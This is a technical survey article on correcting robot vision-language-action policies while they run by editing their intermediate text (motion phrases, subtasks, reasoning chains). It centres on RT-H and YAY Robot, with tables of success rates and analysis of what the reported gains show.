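# Correcting robot behavior by editing intermediate language and reasoning

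## Robot policies that produce language before they act

If a robot's control program produces text before it produces movement, a person can correct the robot while it works by editing that text. For example, if the task is to put a packet of oatmeal in a bowl, the program first outputs a phrase like "move arm left" and then computes motor commands from that phrase and the camera image. A person who sees the robot going wrong can make a *live correction* by typing or speaking a different phrase, which the robot then follows. In *teleoperation*, the older way to step in, a person drives the arm directly, for instance with a virtual-reality controller. That takes equipment and some practice, whereas a live correction takes a keyboard or a microphone.

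The method developed in 2024 through systems that let people edit short motion phrases, commands for whole steps, or several lines of written reasoning. Most controlled tests of whether the robot's movements follow the edited text date from 2026.

### Policies and how they learn

The control program is a *policy*, a learned program that maps the robot's observations and instructions to movements. The observations are camera images and, usually, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. Each movement is a list of numbers that specify how far to shift the gripper in each direction, how to rotate it, and whether to close it. Most recent policies for robot arms predict a short sequence of movements at once, called an *action chunk*, which the robot carries out before querying the policy again, as Kadam and Parsa explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

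Such policies learn mainly by imitation. People teleoperate the robot through a task many times, and a computer records the observation, the instruction and the person's action at every moment. Each recording is a *demonstration*. Training then adjusts the policy until its output in a recorded situation comes close to what the person did there. In the notation of Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, training looks for the policy π that minimises

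average of L(π(o, l), a) over all (o, l, a) in D

where D is the set of demonstrations, o the observation, l the instruction, a the person's action, and L a measure of the distance between the policy's action and the person's. Nothing in the formula rewards finishing the task. The policy reproduces what people did in the situations they recorded, and anywhere else its behavior is extrapolation.

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy made by fine-tuning a vision-language model on demonstrations until it outputs robot actions. The vision-language model has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method, which divides each dimension of the action into 256 bins and gives each bin a token in the model's vocabulary, so that the model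 outputs a movement the same way it outputs a sentence. Other VLAs add a separate set of weights that generates continuous motion.

### Why some policies predict text first

An ordinary VLA goes straight from image and instruction to action. Research groups give different reasons for adding a language step in between. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds one so that different tasks can share training data. The instructions "pick coke can" and "pour a cup" are worded very differently, but the arm moves in much the same way for both until it has hold of the object. A policy that must first name the movement can learn it from both sets of demonstrations. On eight difficult kitchen tasks, this raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over RT-2, a VLA without the extra step. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the phrases with arbitrary numbers standing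 for the same movements, so the wording itself mattered.

Shi and colleagues focus on long tasks. If each of ten steps succeeds nine times in ten, all ten will succeed only about a third of the time. A policy that issues one command per step can command a correction after a mistake and then continue. Zawalski and colleagues want the policy to reason through unfamiliar situations before it moves, much as a person sorting fruit and vegetables onto separate plates first decides which is which. Their VLA, which writes out its reasoning, had a success rate 28 percentage points higher than the model they built it on.

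These arguments hold even if nobody reads the text, but text also lets people intervene. Some VLAs instead predict an image of the near future or pass along a vector of numbers, and a person can do little to edit either. Language is not the only editable form, since Kadam and Parsa list one model, MolmoAct, that produces an editable path for the arm. *Intermediate text* here means any language that a policy produces between receiving its task and choosing its actions, and on which those actions depend.

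### The policy in two stages

Belkhale and colleagues write such a policy as a product:

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) · π_l(a | o, g, z)

Here g is the task description, o is the current observation, z is the intermediate text, and a is the action. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the policy outputs text z and action a, given the camera images and the task. On the right, π_h is the *high-level policy*, which produces the text, and π_l is the *low-level policy*, which turns the text and the images into an action.

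The equation holds for any joint distribution over a and z, so it would be true even of a policy whose low-level part ignored z and gave the same action whatever the text. How far the low-level policy can ignore z depends on the system's design. In the form above, it receives the task g alongside z. This helps it interpret a terse phrase, but g is also a second instruction, which an edit to z doesn't change. The low-level policy of YAY Robot, the system in *Yell At Your Robot*, receives only the observation and the current command, so no other text can conflict with an edited command, though the policy may still follow cues in the camera image instead.

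The two halves can share one network, which RT-H queries twice, or use separate networks, as in YAY Robot. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a review, groups RT-H with π0.5, a 2025 VLA that outputs a subtask and then its actions from a single network. Training either kind of policy requires examples of z paired with the recorded actions. Researchers have derived these labels from the robot's logged motion, from operators who narrated aloud while controlling the robot, and from other AI models that annotated the recordings afterwards.

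### One task, three kinds of text

Belkhale and colleagues tested their policy on eight tasks, including "place oatmeal packet in the bowl." Suppose the gripper already holds the packet and the bowl is to its left.

At the finest level, z is a *language motion*, a short phrase for a movement of the robot, such as "move arm left" here. The phrase does not specify how far or how fast to move, so the low-level policy chooses these details based on the image and the task. Given this phrase, the policy brought the packet precisely above the bowl in the oatmeal task, and in a jar-closing task it moved a lid precisely enough to latch onto the jar.

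A coarser policy would output a *subtask*, a command for one step of a longer task. For the oatmeal, it might first produce "pick up the packet" and then "put the packet in the bowl", and the second command would stay the same through many movements. The levels are not sharply separated in practice. YAY Robot accepts both commands for whole steps and finer ones like "move the sponge a little lower".

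A *reasoning chain* is text of several parts. The chains that Zawalski and colleagues use restate the task, list a plan, pick the current subtask, name a movement, and give the image positions of the gripper and of the objects. For the oatmeal, such a chain could run:

> Task: place the oatmeal packet in the bowl. Plan: grasp the packet, move it over the bowl, release it. Subtask: move the packet over the bowl. Move: left. Gripper: (position in the image). Objects: packet (box around it), bowl (box around it).

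More detailed text is harder for the high-level policy to predict but gives the low-level policy more information about what to do, a trade-off that Belkhale and colleagues describe for motion phrases. A person can use a motion phrase to correct a gripper that is slightly off to one side, but has to give it at the right moment and may need to follow it with several more. A new subtask lasts longer but gives the person less control over the details.

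### Three ways to intervene

The most direct intervention is to replace z. The person supplies a text z′, the system discards z, and the action comes from π_l(a | o, g, z′). For example, if the robot is about to release the packet beside the bowl, the person types "move arm left" and the low-level policy receives those words as z′. When the person stops intervening, the high-level policy resumes producing z.

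A person can also make an *interjection*, a remark whose implications the model has to work out. A low-level policy can't carry out a remark like "That's the sugar dish", so the high-level policy takes the remark u as another input and computes a new text, π_h(z | o, g, u), perhaps "move the packet over the white bowl". Hi Robot, a system from early 2025, works this way. Kadam and Parsa describe it as reasoning over open-ended prompts and live user corrections to produce subtasks for a separate VLA.

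A reasoning chain can also be corrected by rewriting one part and keeping the rest. For example, if the plan is sound but the box labeled as the bowl is around a cereal dispenser, a person or model can correct the box without changing the plan. This may make the chain inconsistent, because the policy chose "Move: left" or "Move: right" based on the wrong object. If so, a person or model has to revise the other parts to match.

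### What a correction needs

Any of these methods works only if the new text is correct and the robot's actions depend on it.

A person's correction can be ambiguous. In *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023), people corrected a robot arm in plain language, and some meant "rotate" and "tilt" from their own point of view while others meant them from the robot's. People can also be wrong about the facts. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) objects that earlier systems typically treated corrections as valid guidance. It proposes that an agent treat a user's claim as a hypothesis until its observations, or a check it makes, support or contradict the claim. Interjections add another source of error, because the high-level policy may misinterpret a correct remark.

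The second condition, that the robot's actions depend on the text, is easier to overlook. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text may merely restate what the camera image already determines. If every demonstration with a packet and a bowl on the table ended with the packet in the bowl, a policy could match the recorded actions from the image alone, and imitation learning would never penalise it for ignoring the words. Its intermediate text would look sensible, but editing that text would not change what the robot does. The paper also stresses that when actions do depend on the text, wrong text misleads the robot as surely as right text corrects it.

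*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) argues that text is too coarse for motor control, since one step of reasoning can span many action chunks and have little bearing on the action needed now. It proposes reasoning in continuous vectors instead, which would remove the language that lets a bystander correct the robot.

How much a policy depends on the text can also vary with where the robot is. *RoboThink* (2026) reports tests in which the robot received the right instruction after carrying out three action chunks of the wrong task. The trained policy then completed the corrected task in only 7% of *rollouts* (attempts from start to finish). When the robot first retraced its movements and then started again, it succeeded in 91%. This is unsurprising with imitation learning, because retracing returns the robot to situations from which the policy has learned to do the new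 task.

A correction succeeds only if the remark leads to the right subtask and the robot then follows that subtask, so the success rates of the two steps multiply. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, 64% of corrections succeed. A developer cannot tell from the overall rate alone which step to fix.

### Language corrections before 2024

People were correcting robots in language well before robot policies produced language themselves. In 2017, Alexander Broad and colleagues built a system for assistive arms that matched a user's sentence to one of a set of corrections engineers had defined by hand. A motion planner then searched for movements that satisfied that correction. Cui and colleagues note that this required a full model of how the surroundings behave.

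Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, replaced the hand-made set with a neural network. The network takes a sentence and an overhead image and predicts a cost map, which assigns each position a number for how undesirable it is. The planner adds this map to its existing costs and looks for a path with a low total cost. An instruction to "stay away from" an object becomes a lasting constraint, while one to "go to the left of" it becomes a temporary goal, after which the robot resumes its original goal. In simulated scenes where the planner had got stuck, one sentence led to success in 81% of cases, and a second raised this to 93%. The task only required the robot to reach a point near some objects, not to handle them.

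In LILAC, a system by Cui and colleagues, users moved a robot arm with a joystick, and their language instructions determined what the joystick did. After "tilt down a little bit", pushing the stick tilted the gripper. The system computed a matrix from the latest sentence and, where relevant, the scene, then multiplied the joystick input by that matrix to get the arm's action, so the arm stayed still when the stick was at rest. Twelve participants completed more tasks with LILAC than with the same scheme without corrections, or with a policy that moved the arm by itself. Some participants relied on corrections for nearly everything and ended up moving the gripper one axis at a time.

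Unlike these earlier robots, the policies of 2024 produce text that a person can overwrite. They also move without help, so a person can correct the robot once and then let it continue alone, whereas LILAC needed someone to steer throughout. Because the corrections take the same form as the policy's own output, developers can later train the policy on them.

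## Replacing a predicted motion phrase during execution

RT-H (Belkhale and colleagues, Google DeepMind and Stanford, 2024) predicts a new language motion, a phrase such as "move arm forward", at every time step. A person can overwrite this phrase.

### Labeling the demonstrations

Training RT-H required a motion phrase for every moment of 100,000 demonstrations. People who annotated the recordings afterwards described the same movement in different words, mislabeled the points where one movement ended and the next began, and misjudged directions because of the camera angle. Belkhale and colleagues therefore computed the phrases from the robot's record of its movements.

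For each step, this record contains nine numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, two for the movement of the robot's base, and one for the gripper opening or closing. Each number has its own words, so a change along the vertical axis becomes "up" or "down". A program discards the numbers below a fixed threshold and puts the rest into words, starting with the largest.

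As an invented example, suppose the arm moves forward by 8 units and down by 1 while the gripper closes by 4, and the threshold is 2. The program drops the downward movement, which is below the threshold, and puts the forward movement first, so the label is "move arm forward and close gripper".

Combinations like this gave more than 2,500 phrases, although only about 250 were in active use. The rules were the same for every task, so a new task needed no extra labeling work.

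Labels made this way always describe what the robot did, so the phrase and the action never conflict during training. They also tie "left" to one axis of the recorded motion. RT-H's operator has to learn this convention, but it doesn't change.

### Two queries to one model

A single vision-language model, the 55-billion-parameter PaLI-X, predicts both the motion phrase and the robot's movement. The first query is "What skill should the robot do to [task]?", and the model outputs a phrase. The second query includes that phrase: "What action should the robot do to [task], with current skill: [motion]?" The model then outputs a string of integers that encodes the movement. Half of the training examples came from the model's original web data, and a quarter were for each query.

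PaLI-X has an encoder that processes the whole input and a decoder that then produces the output one token at a time. In the second query, the phrase enters the encoder with the image and the task, so the model can combine all three before it outputs any part of the action. The researchers also built a version that outputs the phrase and then the action in response to a single query, so the phrase is part of the decoder's output and doesn't go through the encoder. They suggest this may be why that version's predictions were less accurate on recorded data, but the two versions performed about equally well on the robot.

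The two-query design also makes corrections convenient. The motion phrase is already part of a prompt, so replacing it only requires changing a few words of input.

Running two queries one after the other would double the delay, which matters with a model this large. The researchers therefore trained the model to predict the phrase for the next time step in the first query. At each step, the model computes the current action from the phrase it predicted one step earlier, and predicts the next phrase at the same time. It updates the phrase at every step rather than every few steps because the right phrase often changes at a precise moment, such as when the gripper should close.

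### How an operator makes a correction

The operator watches the robot and decides when to intervene, usually because a failure is coming or has just happened. A display can show the model's current predicted phrase, so the operator knows what the robot is about to do. To correct it, the operator presses a key to start correction mode, then types a phrase or uses a hotkey for a common one. The software puts this phrase into the second query in place of the predicted one.

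At fixed intervals, the software prompts the operator to enter a new phrase, keep the current one, or leave correction mode and return control to the model.

Belkhale and colleagues show two typical corrections on their project page. In the jar-opening task, the arm came in too low to grasp the lid, so the operator told it to move up before it hit the jar. In another task, the gripper stopped short of a bowl under a cereal dispenser, so the operator told it to move further forward before grasping. Many rollouts needed help at only one or two stages like these.

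A phrase like "move arm up" stays in effect until the operator replaces it or leaves correction mode, so the arm can overshoot if the operator reacts late.

### Why "move arm left" is not a fixed movement

Belkhale and colleagues tried using a fixed routine for each phrase, so that "move arm left", for example, might always shift the gripper five centimeters to the left. They found this impractical because, for many phrases, no single routine was both safe and efficient across the tasks.

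RT-H instead adapts each movement to the image and the task, as it did with the oatmeal packet and the jar lid. Given the phrase "move arm forward", it moved the gripper towards a napkin dispenser with a slight tilt that made the napkin easier to grasp. At the cereal dispenser, given the same phrase, it angled the gripper slightly downward and rotated it to avoid hitting the dispenser.

The recorded data contain a lot of this variation. Among movements labeled "move arm left", the leftward component averaged 8.2 in the dataset's units, with a standard deviation of 6.3, whereas a fixed routine would have a standard deviation of zero. The arm also tended to sink a little (2.1 on average, standard deviation 3.4), and its rotation varied around all three axes.

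These numbers measure how much variation in the demonstrations the policy had to learn, not whether it picks the right variant. Some of that variation comes from the labeling rules, which ignore small components of a movement. The evidence about the policy itself consists of filmed examples and success rates.

This dependence on context is mostly convenient for the operator, who can correct the robot with three words. But it gives the operator somewhat less control, because the unedited task description still influences the movement.

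The researchers also tried phrases that were unusual for the task. The robot pulled a napkin from the dispenser when the operator used "right and down" or "up and backward". When told to, it also moved its arm away from a jar it was supposed to close, a motion that is rare in the demonstrations of that task. Belkhale and colleagues write that RT-H "often" follows such phrases, but they give examples rather than a success rate. Because RT-H learned by imitation, it probably follows phrases less reliably as the phrases and scenes get further from its training data.

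### How much error comes from the wrong phrase

To find out how much the phrase matters, the researchers compared RT-H's predicted actions with the recorded actions in demonstrations held out of training. They measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences, so lower is better. RT-H used its own predicted phrase in one condition and the true phrase, a label computed from the recorded movement, in another.

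| Recorded data | RT-2 (no phrase) | RT-H, single query | RT-H, predicted phrase | RT-H, true phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 30.2 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Diverse | 27.7 | 25.4 | 23.6 | 17.8 |

The Kitchen data contain 70,000 demonstrations of six kinds of task. The Diverse data add 24 more kinds but only 30,000 demonstrations, and the models in that row were trained on both.

On the Diverse data, the true phrase reduced the error by about a quarter, from 23.6 to 17.8. Belkhale and colleagues describe the gap as 40%, which fits the Kitchen row if the gap is calculated as a percentage of the true-phrase error. Calculated the same way, the gap for the Diverse data is 33%.

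The error can come from wrong phrases or from turning phrases into movement. Wrong phrases probably account for less than a quarter of it, because the labeling program computed the true phrase from the same action the model had to predict, so the phrase reveals part of the answer. Suppose there are two good ways to pull out a napkin and the demonstrator chose the first. If the model predicts the phrase for the second, its error goes up, even though the robot might have succeeded.

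The researchers found this kind of ambiguity in the data. For some single images, the model's top three phrases were all reasonable, even ones as different as "move arm left" and "close gripper."

The remaining error of 17.8 comes both from the low-level policy's mistakes and from differences in demonstrators' speeds and paths that can't be predicted from the images or phrases.

### Success with live corrections

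Without help, RT-H succeeded in 40% of its trials on the eight difficult kitchen tasks, with ten trials per task. Belkhale and colleagues report "near perfect" success overall when a person corrected the phrases, with very high rates even on the tasks that require the most precision. They conclude that errors in predicting the phrase often limit performance. Training the policy on recorded corrections also improved its unaided performance.

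This conclusion seems to conflict with the validation errors, most of which remained when the phrase was right. This may be because the validation error averages over every moment of a task, while a rollout can fail because of a single bad moment. The operator may also compensate for imprecise movement by seeing the result of each phrase and following it with a second one. Live correction therefore shows that motion phrases are enough to steer this arm through these tasks, but not that every uncorrected failure began with a wrong phrase.

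Ten trials per task is also a small sample. A robot that succeeds in all ten could have a true success rate as low as 72%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

Chance can also make a correction look effective when a rollout fails and then succeeds on a second attempt with the correction. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports that three runs of a different policy from the same random seed, without intervention, disagreed on the outcome for 39–60% of seeds. This variation could explain a gain of a few points, but not an increase from 40% to nearly 100%.

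A version of RT-H trained on corrections could still get stuck on "close gripper" in the oatmeal task. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the operator could resolve this by following up with "move arm up", or that the developers could run more rounds of correction.

The evidence on unseen tasks is more limited, consisting of demonstrations without success rates. With corrections from an operator, RT-H unstacked cups and put an apple in a jar, though neither task was in its training data. It picked up the cups without help and needed corrections only afterward. It also picked up the apple and carried it close to the jar before the operator stepped in.

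### Later tests with people

In *Phoenix*, Xia, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of human correction of motion phrases in a simulator, using a variant of RT-H with two separate networks. A vision-language model chose one of 37 phrases five times a second, and a smaller policy used the phrase and the camera images to produce 20 actions a second. On nine tasks, such as stacking blocks and threading, the system succeeded in 46.9% of trials by itself and 78.9% when people replaced the wrong phrases.

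That is a large gain, but the result is still well short of RT-H's near-perfect one. With corrected phrases, the robot succeeded in all ten trials on four of the tasks. On the two hardest, the more difficult versions of stacking three blocks and assembling three pieces, success rose from 16% and 4% to only 40% each. Xia and colleagues treat human correction as an upper bound for any system that corrects phrases automatically. If so, the remaining failures on those tasks come from the low-level policy or from a vocabulary that is too coarse for them. The bound is approximate, because the researchers ran ten trials per task with a person and 50 without, and people can miss the right moment to make a correction.

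When the researchers joined the phrase and image features into one input, the low-level policy tended to rely on the image and neglect the phrase. They therefore fed the two in at different stages of the network to make the policy depend more on the phrase. They also gave each of the 37 phrases its own learned vector, because existing language models represented the phrases too similarly. With this design, the operator has to choose from a fixed list and cannot type a new phrase.

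In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had a person replace the high-level policy entirely on a real robot arm. This tests how well the low-level policy can be steered, but not whether a person can correct a model's bad predictions.

The researchers used AI models to annotate an existing set of demonstrations with nearly two million commands. Some were subtasks, some were motions like "move left", and others gave pixel positions in the camera image. These commands replaced the original task description during training. The operator could change the command at most once every two seconds, so they could not drive the arm step by step.

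With every kind of command available, the operator completed the tasks nearly 100% of the time. When limited to one kind, the operator did best with motion phrases. The policy also used context to interpret these phrases. When told to "move left", it moved left towards an object. It received no separate task description, so it must have taken this context from the image. RT-H can also use the task. An operator who wants the arm to move into empty space may find this behavior unhelpful.

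### How detailed the phrase should be

Belkhale and colleagues found some evidence of the trade-off between guidance and ease of prediction when they replaced their phrases with 256 numbered clusters of similar actions. The clusters did better on the two jar tasks, which were the hardest, but slightly worse on average. They suspect that the clusters captured finer differences in movement and that numbers were harder for the model to predict than words. They also considered more detailed phrases, such as "move arm forward slowly", and phrases that name an object, such as "grasp the object handle". The latter would probably need human annotation or reliable object tracking.

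When a person supplies the text, it no longer matters how hard the phrase is to predict. What matters is whether the person can say what they mean and whether the policy can carry it out. Chen and colleagues found that the best kind of command depended on the task:

- Motion phrases worked best when the task involved spatial relations.
- Pixel positions worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the policy could reach for a point in the image without recognizing the object's name.
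- Task and subtask commands were never the best choice overall, but they were reliable for the familiar parts of a task.

Repeating a coarse command can reproduce the mistake it was meant to correct. In one example, a robot taking commands from a vision-language model reached for a vegetable instead of a hammer. Repeating "reach for the hammer" would have led to the same mistake. The model instead told the robot to move right and up to the hammer's handle. Xia and colleagues saw a similar difference in simulation with automatic corrections. Correcting subtasks raised success from 43.8% to 48.0%, while correcting motion phrases raised it from 46.9% to 57.8%.

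Several later systems train on motion phrases of varying detail. *InstructVLA* (2025) adopts RT-H's idea but compares the robot's state at the beginning and end of a short window. It reduces each of six components of the movement to −1, 0 or 1, which allows 729 combinations, and translates the result into a fixed vocabulary. *LAP* (2026) generates movement descriptions from templates so that its training targets resemble ordinary language. Half are relative to the robot's base and half to its gripper, as specified in the prompt. An operator's interface could also specify whether "left" in a correction is relative to the base or the gripper.

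The phrases in *EgoLAP* (2026) include distances and angles, as in "move forward 8 cm" or "tilt forward 10 degrees". The system uses the same template to describe people's hands in videos, as if they were robot arms. Belkhale and colleagues proposed this way of learning from human videos in 2024. An operator could use the numbers to limit a movement in advance and avoid overshooting, but would have to judge centimeters by eye.

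*MotorMind* (2026) returns to fixed movements. A general vision-language model chooses a direction and a distance or angle, and a conventional controller executes exactly that movement. Belkhale and colleagues had tried GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, in 2024 but could not get reasonable motion phrases from it. After each batch of movements, *MotorMind* sends the model new images and measurements of what the robot actually did. The model can then correct a movement that was too short or too long, which RT-H leaves to the learned low-level policy.

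A system can also turn a person's sentence into a fixed adjustment to the robot's actions, without passing the words to the policy. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), someone watches a video of a failed rollout and says, for example, "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." The system converts this into an axis, a direction, a size and a time window, and applies the adjustment on a later attempt. This works without retraining, even with a policy that never learned motion phrases. But the adjustment happens at a fixed time, so it would come at the wrong moment if the robot reached the object a second later than in the video. An RT-H operator can avoid this problem by waiting until the gripper is in position before typing.

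## Overriding a predicted subtask by voice

YAY Robot (Shi et al., Stanford and Berkeley, 2024) accepts spoken commands such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider" while a two-armed robot packs a bag, prepares trail mix or cleans a plate. An operator cannot express a command like this in RT-H's motion phrases.

### A switch between two commands

YAY Robot's high-level and low-level policies are separate networks, and a live correction changes only which command the low-level one receives:

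π(a | o) = π_l(a | o, z_user) if the user has given a command

π(a | o) = π_l(a | o, z_h) otherwise

Here z_user is the user's command and z_h is the command to which the high-level policy assigns the highest probability. The same low-level policy executes either command, and its input doesn't indicate who chose it. A correction therefore works only if the low-level policy has already learned to carry out the kind of command people give when something goes wrong.

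Both networks represent commands as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together. An existing language model, DistilBERT, computes them. The high-level policy predicts an embedding rather than composing a sentence, and the system picks the command in the training data whose embedding is closest. The policy takes images from up to four moments, one second apart, because a single image can fit several commands. For example, when the robot is close to the food containers, "tilt the scoop down" and "go a bit higher" can both be reasonable.

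The user can give commands other than the recorded ones, since DistilBERT can embed any sentence. But if a command is unlike anything in the training data, the low-level policy has to extrapolate.

The low-level policy receives the command's embedding, the robot's joint positions and images from four cameras, two on its wrists. It outputs action chunks of target positions for both arms. The embedding scales and shifts the image features, so the command affects how the policy processes the images.

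### Recording commands and corrections

RT-H's labels came from the robot's record of its own movements, but you can't tell from joint positions that an arm is putting a sponge into a bag. Labeling the videos afterwards is slow when each recording contains dozens of short skills, so Shi and colleagues had their operators narrate instead. An operator said what they were about to do, such as "pick up the sponge", and then teleoperated the arms to do it. The speech recognition model Whisper transcribed the audio, and software matched the text to the recorded movements.

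The bag-packing data contained 1,170 recordings with 41,517 labeled segments and 1,054 different commands. About a fifth of those commands occurred only once or twice. The other tasks had fewer commands, with 104 for trail mix and 33 for plate cleaning.

Operators make mistakes too, and a policy that imitates everything they do will learn those mistakes. The operators therefore had two foot pedals, one for a new instruction and one for a correction. If an operator missed the sponge, they pressed the correction pedal and said something like "move to the left" before trying again. The researchers dropped the segment before the correction and kept the correction itself, so that the policy learns to recover from a bad position without learning the mistake that led to it.

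The evidence that this filtering helps is weak. Shi and colleagues tested it on a policy that maps images directly to actions, without commands. Training on the filtered data raised the policy's success at packing one item from 10% to 25%, a difference of three trials out of 20. At packing two items, the policy trained on unfiltered data did slightly better.

Demonstrations of operators recovering from their own mistakes were not enough, because robots and people fail in different situations. Shi and colleagues trained a policy on the data they had, watched it work, and noted each time they wished they could correct it, for example by telling it to adjust its gripper slightly. They then recorded demonstrations of those adjustments and labeled them separately, so that a user could request a skill such as "move the left arm towards me" during any part of the task. They state that the method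 assumes the original demonstrations already contain varied, reusable correction skills. With those skills in the data, nobody has to teleoperate the robot again to collect corrections later.

### From "stop" to a new movement

Suppose the robot is holding the sponge and its current command is "put the sponge into the bag", but the opening is too narrow. The user says "stop" ("pardon" also works), which interrupts the robot so it doesn't continue the mistake while the user talks. The user then says "use the sponge to open the bag." The system converts these words into an embedding and gives it to the low-level policy in place of the high-level policy's command. The low-level policy uses this embedding, the current images and the joint positions to predict a new action chunk, which moves the sponge against the opening.

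When the override ends, the high-level policy goes back to choosing a command every four seconds, the average length of a skill. If the bag is now open, the new images may lead it to predict "put the sponge into the bag" again. The system also saves the user's command with the images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for reaction time. The developers can later train the high-level policy on this data.

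Some mistakes, such as pouring nuts onto the table, can't be undone. In the trail mix task, users therefore also intervened before the robot poured, by having it change the angle of its gripper or the position of the bag.

The trail mix vocabulary includes preferences like "I want some M&Ms". The low-level policy learned these as names for particular movements, just like "pick up the bag". YAY Robot has no component that infers what an unfamiliar remark implies.

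### Success rates with live corrections

The paper's introduction reports a "real-time improvement from 15% to 50%" from live corrections. These figures are the smallest and largest gains at any single stage of a task, not success rates before and after correction. The results section gives gains at each stage of 25–50% in bag packing, 30–45% in trail mix and 15–25% in plate cleaning, and the uncorrected policy didn't score 15% at any stage of any task. The gains must be in percentage points, because the uncorrected robot never packed all three items and a relative gain can't be calculated from zero.

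The ranges in the last column of the table are the uncorrected success rates plus these gains. The "no commands" column is for the policy that maps images directly to actions.

| Task and stage | No commands | YAY Robot, uncorrected | YAY Robot, live corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag: one item | 25% | 65% | 90–100% |
| Bag: two items | 0% | 20% | 45–70% |
| Bag: three items | 0% | 0% | 25–50% |
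| Trail mix: one ingredient | 60% | 55% | 85–100% |
| Trail mix: two ingredients | 20% | 35% | 65–80% |
| Trail mix: three ingredients | 5% | 20% | 50–65% |
| Plate: plate and sponge ready | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Plate: candies removed | 55% | 60% | 85% |

For the plate, the gain of 25 points must come from cleaning, because preparation already succeeded 85% of the time and could gain at most 15. The cleaning score counts how many of 12 gummy candies the robot wiped off, not how many trials it completed.

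Each stage builds on the one before, and a second item counts only if the first stays in the bag, so the rates fall from one row to the next. With 20 trials per evaluation, the robot filled the bag in none of the uncorrected trials and in somewhere between five and ten of the corrected ones. Even five successes are unlikely to be luck, because if corrections made no difference, all five would fall among the corrected trials only about 2% of the time.

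Much of this gain came from skills the robot already had but didn't use. The high-level policy had corrections in its training data, but before fine-tuning it mostly predicted the next step of the task and rarely issued a correction. When the robot was about to miss an object, a person could say "move to the left", and the low-level policy could carry that out. Corrections also helped in unusual situations, such as when the marker pen slid under the transparent bag.

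The people giving the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, which suggests that the interface doesn't require technical training. But operators like them also recorded the demonstrations, so they probably knew which wordings the robot responded to, and a newcomer might do worse.

### Replacing the high-level policy

Shi and colleagues also tested a version in which a script, rather than a person or the learned policy, chose the commands. The script was the best sequence of commands they had observed in earlier rollouts. It did as much as 30% worse than the uncorrected policy because it moved on to the next step even when the last one had failed.

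The researchers also tried GPT-4V. Every four seconds, it received images from the four cameras and chose from a list of the 50 most useful commands. Its first two or three choices were usually reasonable, but after that it misjudged where objects were. In one case, it wrongly judged that the robot had picked up the sponge, which was still on the table, and told the robot to put it in the bag. When the researchers pointed out the error, it chose "lower the gripper", although the gripper was already touching the table. Photos from better angles didn't solve the problem.

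This result is specific to a model that is now old. In 2026, Chen and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3.0, to command their policy on tasks with several steps, and the combination made more progress than a VLA working alone. In *CoachSI* (2026), a vision-language model chooses only from a short list of steps for each task. Before every action chunk, it selects the first step that the robot hasn't finished. The selected step replaces the instruction to a fixed policy, which is the same switch as in YAY Robot, except that a model makes it instead of the user.

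In another test, Shi and colleagues replaced the embeddings with arbitrary numbers, one for each of the 1,054 bag-packing commands. Performance fell, and the high-level policy occasionally produced unreasonable commands. The researchers suspect that embeddings let the policy apply what it learns about one command to others with similar meanings. Using arbitrary numbers would also limit live correction to the listed commands, because any other sentence would have no number.

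### The ceiling set by the low-level policy

Even when a person could correct any command, the robot failed to pack all three items in at least half of its trials and failed to finish the trail mix in at least a third.

Shi and colleagues treat the person as a nearly optimal high-level policy. If S(π_h, π_l) is the success rate of a pair of policies, the best that any high-level policy can achieve with a given low-level policy is

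C(π_l) = max over π_h of S(π_h, π_l)

This ceiling depends only on the low-level policy and the commands it accepts. Better planning can bring the robot closer to it but can't raise it. The researchers conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level policy, particularly because training the high-level policy on recorded corrections had already brought the robot's unaided performance close to its performance with spoken corrections.

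The measured rates are only an estimate of C, and probably a low one. People notice problems late or choose the wrong words, and a quicker correction might have worked in some of the failed trials. However, slow reactions seem unlikely to explain failures in half of the trials when the user can stop the robot and think. The precision the tasks require is probably a better explanation. The tape holder fits into the bag with about two millimeters to spare, and "a bit to the left" can't specify a movement that precisely, so the low-level policy has to supply the precision.

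According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), correcting robots through language subtasks also requires feedback on whether the robot's behavior matches the command. In YAY Robot, the person watching provides that feedback but can't compensate for a policy that connects the words to the wrong movement.

### Raising the ceiling with more kinds of command

Chen and colleagues got near-perfect results with a human operator, which shows that a low-level policy can be capable of much better performance. When a command needed a position, such as a carrot's, the operator left a placeholder and filled it in by clicking on the camera image.

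Relabeling existing recordings, which originally had only 38,000 task labels, changed which commands the policy could follow without any new demonstrations. The near-perfect score shows that a policy can have skills that its usual commands can't bring out. However, the tasks were easier than packing a bag with two arms, so relabeling might not have solved YAY Robot's problem.

The operator did better with any single kind of command, including subtasks, than by giving the policy only the task description. But when Gemini 3.0 replaced the operator, it made less progress if it could issue only subtasks than if it could also issue motion and position commands, even with the same history and prompt.

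### Coaching a robot through an unfamiliar task

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has built subtask commands into its models since π0.5, which updates the subtask less often than the actions, according to *Physical AI*. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor whose subtask can come from a learned high-level policy or a person. The prompt begins with text like "Task: peel vegetables. Subtask: pick up the peeler." A person coaching the robot changes only the subtask, so the subtask can conflict with the task description, as in RT-H.

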